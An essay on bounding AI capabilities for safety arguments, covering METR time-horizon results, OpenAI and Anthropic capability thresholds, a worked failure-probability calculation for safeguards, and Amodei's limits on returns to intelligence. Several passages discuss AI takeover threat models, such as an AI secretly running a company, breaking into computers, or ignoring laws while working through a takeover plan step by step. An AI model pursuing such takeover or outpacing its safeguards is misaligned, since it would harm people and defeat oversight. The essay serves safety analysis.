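METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In the rest of the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required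 judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Records of real work show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that AI is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long.

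How reassuring this is depends on the threat. An AI that secretly ran a company would face unclear goals, slow feedback and other people, so Naam's figures may be the better guide to its performance. An AI that breaks into a computer can usually tell at once whether it has succeeded, which makes the attack more like one of METR's tasks. A bound based on messy office work could therefore be much too low for hacking.

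### What capability thresholds assume

Some developers base safety rules on such measurements. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches Critical if it can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

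On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. The second claim is stronger, because a developer that thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold can't rule out a crossing but has no grounds for announcing one. Requiring safeguards as soon as a crossing can't be ruled out leaves a margin for error, which is useful when the tests give no firm upper limit.

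Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so it sets a minimum for ability but no maximum. A model that barely qualifies and one that could break into any computer on Earth would both be rated Critical, even though safeguards that work for the first might fail against the second.

Anthropic sets two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, and the lower one has a maximum. CB-1 covers serious help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones that could do much more damage. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The safeguards for CB-1 only have to work on models below CB-2, so they can be adequate without being perfect, provided that Anthropic notices when a model reaches CB-2. Above CB-2 there is again no maximum.

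Even with a numerical threshold, it can be hard to notice when AI has crossed it. Anthropic has set another threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and in August the company said its models hadn't reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR found progress in October was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI.

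The best estimate was almost at the threshold, and the range extended well above and below it. Cotra thought Anthropic had probably crossed it, according to a statement Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed much of METR's reasoning from the public version. A measured bound can be tested in principle, but sometimes only by people to whom the developer gives access.

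### From uncertain ability to a probability of failure

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of premise matters. Suppose a safeguard fails if the AI's 50% time horizon, c, is above a limit, c*, of 40 hours. The developer's best guess is that c will be 10 hours when people start to use the AI, so the margin is two doublings.

The developer isn't certain of this. Suppose its uncertainty follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, with a median m of 10 hours and a standard deviation of σ doublings. The probability of failure is then

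P(c > c*) = 1 − Φ(log₂(c*/m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If σ is 1, the developer thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the horizon is between 5 and 20 hours. If σ is 3, the same chance covers everything from 75 minutes to 80 hours. The table also includes a stronger safeguard, which fails only above 160 hours.

| Assumption about the AI's ability | Failure probability, limit of 40 hours | Failure probability, limit of 160 hours |
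|---|---|---|
| Narrow uncertainty (σ = 1) | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Wide uncertainty (σ = 3) | 25% | 9% |
| Unlimited ability | 100% | 100% |

For the same best guess, the weaker safeguard is about 11 times as likely to fail when uncertainty is wide as when it is narrow. To reduce the probability of failure to 1%, the developer would need a safeguard that holds up to about 50 hours in the narrow case and about 1,260 hours in the wide one. Better measurement can therefore improve safety as much as greatly strengthening the safeguard.

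The two intervals METR gave for Sol differ by about this much. The interval from 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings, and the one from 13 to 11,400 hours spans nearly ten. If we treat them as bell curves, σ is about 0.8 for the first and 2.5 for the second.

Assuming unlimited ability makes failure certain for any safeguard with a finite limit. The result is the same for a limit of 40 hours as for one of 160, so the assumption can't help anyone choose between them. It is also a stronger claim than saying the AI's ability is unknown. In this model, the probability of failure stays below 50% however large σ becomes, as long as the median is below the limit. Getting to 100% requires claiming that the AI's ability is above every limit.

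One weakness of the calculation is that it treats ability as a single number. A time horizon for software tasks may be a poor guide to skill at persuasion, for example, so a developer would need a separate estimate and limit for each way its safeguard could fail.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggests a way to think about the limits of intelligence task by task. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. Amodei asks how much better a task would go with more intelligence, given everything else the task requires. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots don't help much if it has run out of planes.

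He names five things that can limit the benefit:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and experiments run at their own pace.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists are already very clever, and a smarter one would still have to wait for a larger accelerator.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits slow things down.
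- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation requires some minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing faster experiments, though not physical laws. He guessed that millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. That is an enormous acceleration, but far less than unlimited intelligence would produce if nothing else limited progress.

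The same questions can bound a risk argument if we ask, for each step of a takeover plan, what the AI would need besides intelligence. Finding a flaw in a program that it can copy and test requires little else, so the returns to intelligence may stay high well beyond human ability. Developing a new weapon also requires materials and experiments, and more intelligence helps less while those are scarce. This approach is more useful than a general cap on intelligence because it allows an AI to be vastly superhuman at one step and barely better than people at the next.

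Amodei wrote the list to estimate benefits, and one of the five limits applies differently to a hostile AI. An AI that respects people will obey the law and wait for a clinical trial to finish, but Amodei acknowledges that a hostile one may do neither. People could still resist it, but their rules alone wouldn't restrain it.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* considers the dangers of AI at about the same level. He imagined a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and thought it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried. So although Amodei set out these limits, he doesn't regard them as protection. Even if diminishing returns kept an AI from working miracles, it could still be powerful enough to take over the world.

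METR's study of Anthropic provides a rough measurement of such limits. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Progress had only about doubled. If 45% of the work still ran at its old speed, a twelvefold speedup of the rest would double the overall pace. But the productivity figure comes from informal polls and compares work with and without AI, while the progress figure compares this year with last. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

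### How long a bound lasts

A bound based on measurement needs an expiry date. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart suggested for recent models, a margin of two doublings lasts eight months. In the invented example, the median would then be 40 hours, and the safeguard would have a 50% chance of failing under either amount of uncertainty. Testing takes up part of those eight months, and METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic would take more than half of one doubling period.

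Slower progress would make every bound last longer. Amodei has called for developers to slow down together, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, describes the legislation Amodei wants. Mowshowitz also warns against fixed lists of what AI will be able to do, because it will gain abilities that nobody thought to consider. A measured bound covers only the abilities that someone measured.

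Assuming unlimited ability avoids both problems, because a design that is safe at every level of ability needs no retesting when a better model appears and doesn't depend on testers having thought of every ability. But nobody has such a design yet, so an engineer who approves only safeguards that withstand unlimited ability would have to reject all the available ones. If the developer released the model anyway, the engineer couldn't say which safeguards to use.
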